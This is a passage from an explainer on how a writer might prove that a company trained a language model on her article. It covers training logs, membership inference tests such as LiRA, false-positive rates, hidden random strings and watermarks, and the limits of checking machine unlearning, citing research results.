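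The log also has to begin with random weights. Otherwise the company could train on the article first, start the log afterwards, and pass every check without falsifying anything. Replacing the writer's page with an identical repost would still produce no error for an auditor to find. To detect the swap, the auditor would need to know which files the company had collected and in what order the program was supposed to use them.

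### Comparing the model with others

Without a log of the training data, the only evidence of what a model was trained on is its behaviour. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied the problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data would reveal something private about that patient.

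One of the strongest methods, LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares two explanations of the model's behaviour. An expert trains many models similar to the company's, some with the article and some without, and measures each one's loss on it. The expert fits one bell curve to the losses of each group and calculates

Λ = p_in(loss of the company's model) / p_out(loss of the company's model)

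where p_in is the height of the curve for models trained with the article and p_out the height for those trained without it. A ratio above 1 favours the writer.

Suppose the models trained with the article have an average loss of 2.9 and the others 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the company's model has a loss of 2.85, Λ is about 2.7. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 73 percent chance that the company used the article. But if the company used only one in a hundred articles of this kind, the chance is still below 3 percent.

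In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the method under conditions no real accuser could match. They trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's design, so they knew exactly which documents each had been trained on. With one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, where guessing gives 0.5. It rose much higher with repetition. A model with 140 million weights reached 0.797 after ten passes through its data, and nearly 1 when the dataset was much smaller and it made 13 passes or more.

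These are averages over many documents, but the writer needs to know about one. To study individual documents, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16,777,216 web documents. They tested each model in turn, using the other 127 for comparison. About 64 models had trained on any given document, so the researchers could see how the test result for that document changed from one model to the next.

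For documents that a model had trained on, the average probability of a correct verdict was 0.543, and the average standard deviation between models was 0.143. If a document had exactly these figures and its results followed a bell curve, the probability would fall below 0.5 for about 38 percent of the models trained on it, and the verdict for those models would be wrong. Many documents had averages even closer to 0.5, so the verdict on them was little better than chance. Others were consistently easier to detect, especially longer documents and those used late in training.

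Choosing only the clearest cases didn't solve the problem. Of the 1,000 documents that the method marked most strongly as training data for one model, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not, even though half of all the candidates were. The researchers also couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the 713 in a reasonable number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

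Repeating the whole procedure can also change which examples it flags. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) ran it twelve times on CIFAR-10 pictures, changing only the seed. Each run used 256 newly trained classifiers and a threshold meant to flag only one in 100,000 pictures wrongly. On average, two runs had in common about half of the pictures that either one flagged. All twelve runs flagged 367 (7.6 percent) of the 4,833 pictures that at least one run flagged.

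Because each run also trained new models to test, this figure doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree about one company's model. It does show that a picture that's easy to detect in one set of models may not be easy to detect in another. Rankings were more consistent between runs. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 pictures by how easily the method detected them, the average correlation between two runs was 0.83. The method may therefore be more useful for finding the kinds of data a developer should worry about than for deciding a single case.

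They also calculated what percentage of accusations would be correct if few of the candidates had been in training. For classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, 91 percent of accusations were correct on average when one candidate in ten was a training picture, and 67 percent when one in a hundred was. For classifiers that started from a pretrained model, the figures were 71 and 49 percent.

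An accused company can also show a judge that the writer's test flags texts the company certainly never used. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that such tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples but not which member of the group was in the training data.

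### The missing false-positive rate

If the writer goes to court with a test result, the judge will want to know how often the test accuses an innocent company. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can supply this number for a large commercial model. In the notation used earlier, it is

false-positive rate = Pr[the test flags article x in M], where M ~ Train(D \ {x})

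The probability is defined over the population of reference models, so estimating it requires training some of them. The writer doesn't know the company's corpus or exact training procedure, and she couldn't afford the training runs even if she did.

The simplest substitute researchers have proposed is to run the test on articles published after the model's cutoff date, which the model can't have trained on, and count how many the test flags. But newer articles mention new events and people, so they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. Even if the articles were comparable, the count could miss a high false-positive rate for one particular article. Suppose half of all reference models happen to predict the writer's article very well, perhaps because of their random seed, and none of them predicts other unseen articles well. The test would appear to produce no false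 positives, although its true false-positive rate for her article is 50 percent.

Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but this method helps only writers who published in that short period. The company may have collected their newspaper's pages a year earlier, and the stated cutoff may also be wrong.

A third proposal compares the published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that Harry Potter could just as easily have been Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the novels from its corpus. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and news about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly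 indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne. We can't get that corpus, just as we can't get one from a world without Rick Astley's song. The writer's drafts have the same weakness, since the columnist quoted the published version and nobody quoted the drafts.

The argument applies to ordinary text and to models whose training outsiders can't repeat. Hayes and colleagues could measure false positives because they had trained all the models themselves. If a court ordered a company to hand over its corpus, the writer's expert could search it for the article, which would be better evidence than any test of the model.

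### A random string in the page

Before publishing, the writer could have prepared for the dispute by adding something random to each page, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, such as a nine-digit number that readers don't see. If a model later assigns that number a higher probability than almost all the other numbers she might have drawn, the page's text was probably in the training data.

Let N be the number of possible strings. The expert ranks them all by how probable the model finds them, and accuses the company only if the real one is among the top k. Then

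false-positive rate ≤ k / N

At most k strings can be in a model's top k, whatever its weights. If the writer's choice of string could not have influenced the model, then her string, drawn at random from all N, has at most a k/N chance of being one of them. This holds for every such model, so the expert doesn't need to know how the company trained it or to train any reference models.

With nine digits, N is a billion. If the expert accuses only when the real number ranks in the top 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. Even a cutoff of ten million would keep the rate to 1 percent. Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so the expert can instead draw 999 other numbers at random and check whether the real one ranks above all of them. An innocent company would be wrongly accused at most once in a thousand times.

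The effect of a single hidden number may be too small to detect, but evidence from several pages can be combined. Suppose the writer published 20 articles, each with its own random number, and eight of the 20 numbers rank in the top tenth of their lists. For a model that never trained on any of the numbers, typically two would rank that high, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 2,400.

The guarantee depends on the hidden number being random and on nobody else having spread it. The writer would need to show that she drew the number before publication, perhaps by leaving a sealed list with a third party. If the site that reposted her article also copied the number, a high rank shows only that the company trained on her page or a copy of it. A low rank doesn't prove that the company left the article out, because its cleaning program may have removed hidden text while keeping the article.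 The method also doesn't work for anything she published before she started using it, and the expert needs access to the model's probabilities.

A watermark spreads the random signal across a text's word choices. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the author, or a program that rewrites the text, favours the green ones. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contained 28 green tokens when about nine would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. They report that a model trained on such text can become detectably more likely to use green words, even if only 5 percent of its training text had the watermark. Some writers, such as journalists, may object to a program changing their words.

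For text with no such preparation, the remaining evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is a long, unpredictable recital of the kind discussed earlier.

### Deletions that an examiner can't see

The company might instead admit that it used the article but say it has since retrained the model without it. The writer's expert might then compare the old and new models and find no sign that the article was removed.

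That result doesn't mean the company lied. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models from scratch on two datasets, leaving out one example at a time, so they knew each deletion was real. They then checked whether a membership test could recognise each deletion without raising too many false alarms when a different example was missing, and it failed on many of them. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the test succeeded only after the researchers gave it internal measurements beyond the 36 dimensions that the model's final layer used. It missed other deletions whatever they measured.

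A simpler experiment shows how the choice of measurement can hide a deletion. Luo and colleagues trained a model to produce pairs of a colour and a shape, with 16 colours, 16 shapes and each of the 256 combinations once in the training data. They then retrained it without one combination, such as the red circle, and drew 1,020 outputs. If each model produces its remaining pairs equally often, these are the expected counts:

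| Count in 1,020 outputs | Nothing removed | Red circle removed | Red triangle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red shapes | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Circles | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| Red circles | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The number of red shapes varies by about seven or eight from one set of outputs to the next, so a drop from 64 to 60 is too small to detect. The drop would also be the same whichever red shape was missing. The absence of red circles is much more informative, because a model that could still produce them would produce none in 1,020 outputs only about 2 percent of the time.

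Luo and colleagues counted a deletion as detectable if an evaluator recognised it at least 90 percent of the time and confused it with any other deletion at most 5 percent of the time. Using the same outputs, evaluators that counted combinations of colour and shape met this standard for all 256 pairs, while evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately met it for none.

They also proved a limit on how far a few measurements can go. Suppose an evaluator gives each of n examples its own score, calculated as a weighted sum of d shared measurements. The score should be high when that example is missing, and no other deletion should produce more than a fraction ρ of it. Then

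d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

If other deletions must have no effect, ρ is 0 and the evaluator needs as many measurements as there are examples. Separate counts of 16 colours and 16 shapes give 30 independent measurements, because each set of counts has to add up to 1,020. With 30 measurements and 256 examples, ρ can't be lower than about 0.17. In the experiment it was much worse, at 0.775. The bound doesn't apply to scores that combine the measurements in more complicated ways, but it suggests that a few test questions can't verify deletions for everyone whose work is in a large corpus.

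An evaluator can also mistake a partial deletion for a complete one. In another test, Luo and colleagues considered requests to delete two records at once. For each request, they looked for a score that other deletions would raise to no more than a quarter of the value it should reach after the requested deletion. They found such a score for all 120 possible requests when the other deletions involved neither record, but for none when the comparison also included deletions of just one of the two. If the writer asks the company to remove both her page and the repost, her expert should therefore first try the test on a model that lacks only one of them.
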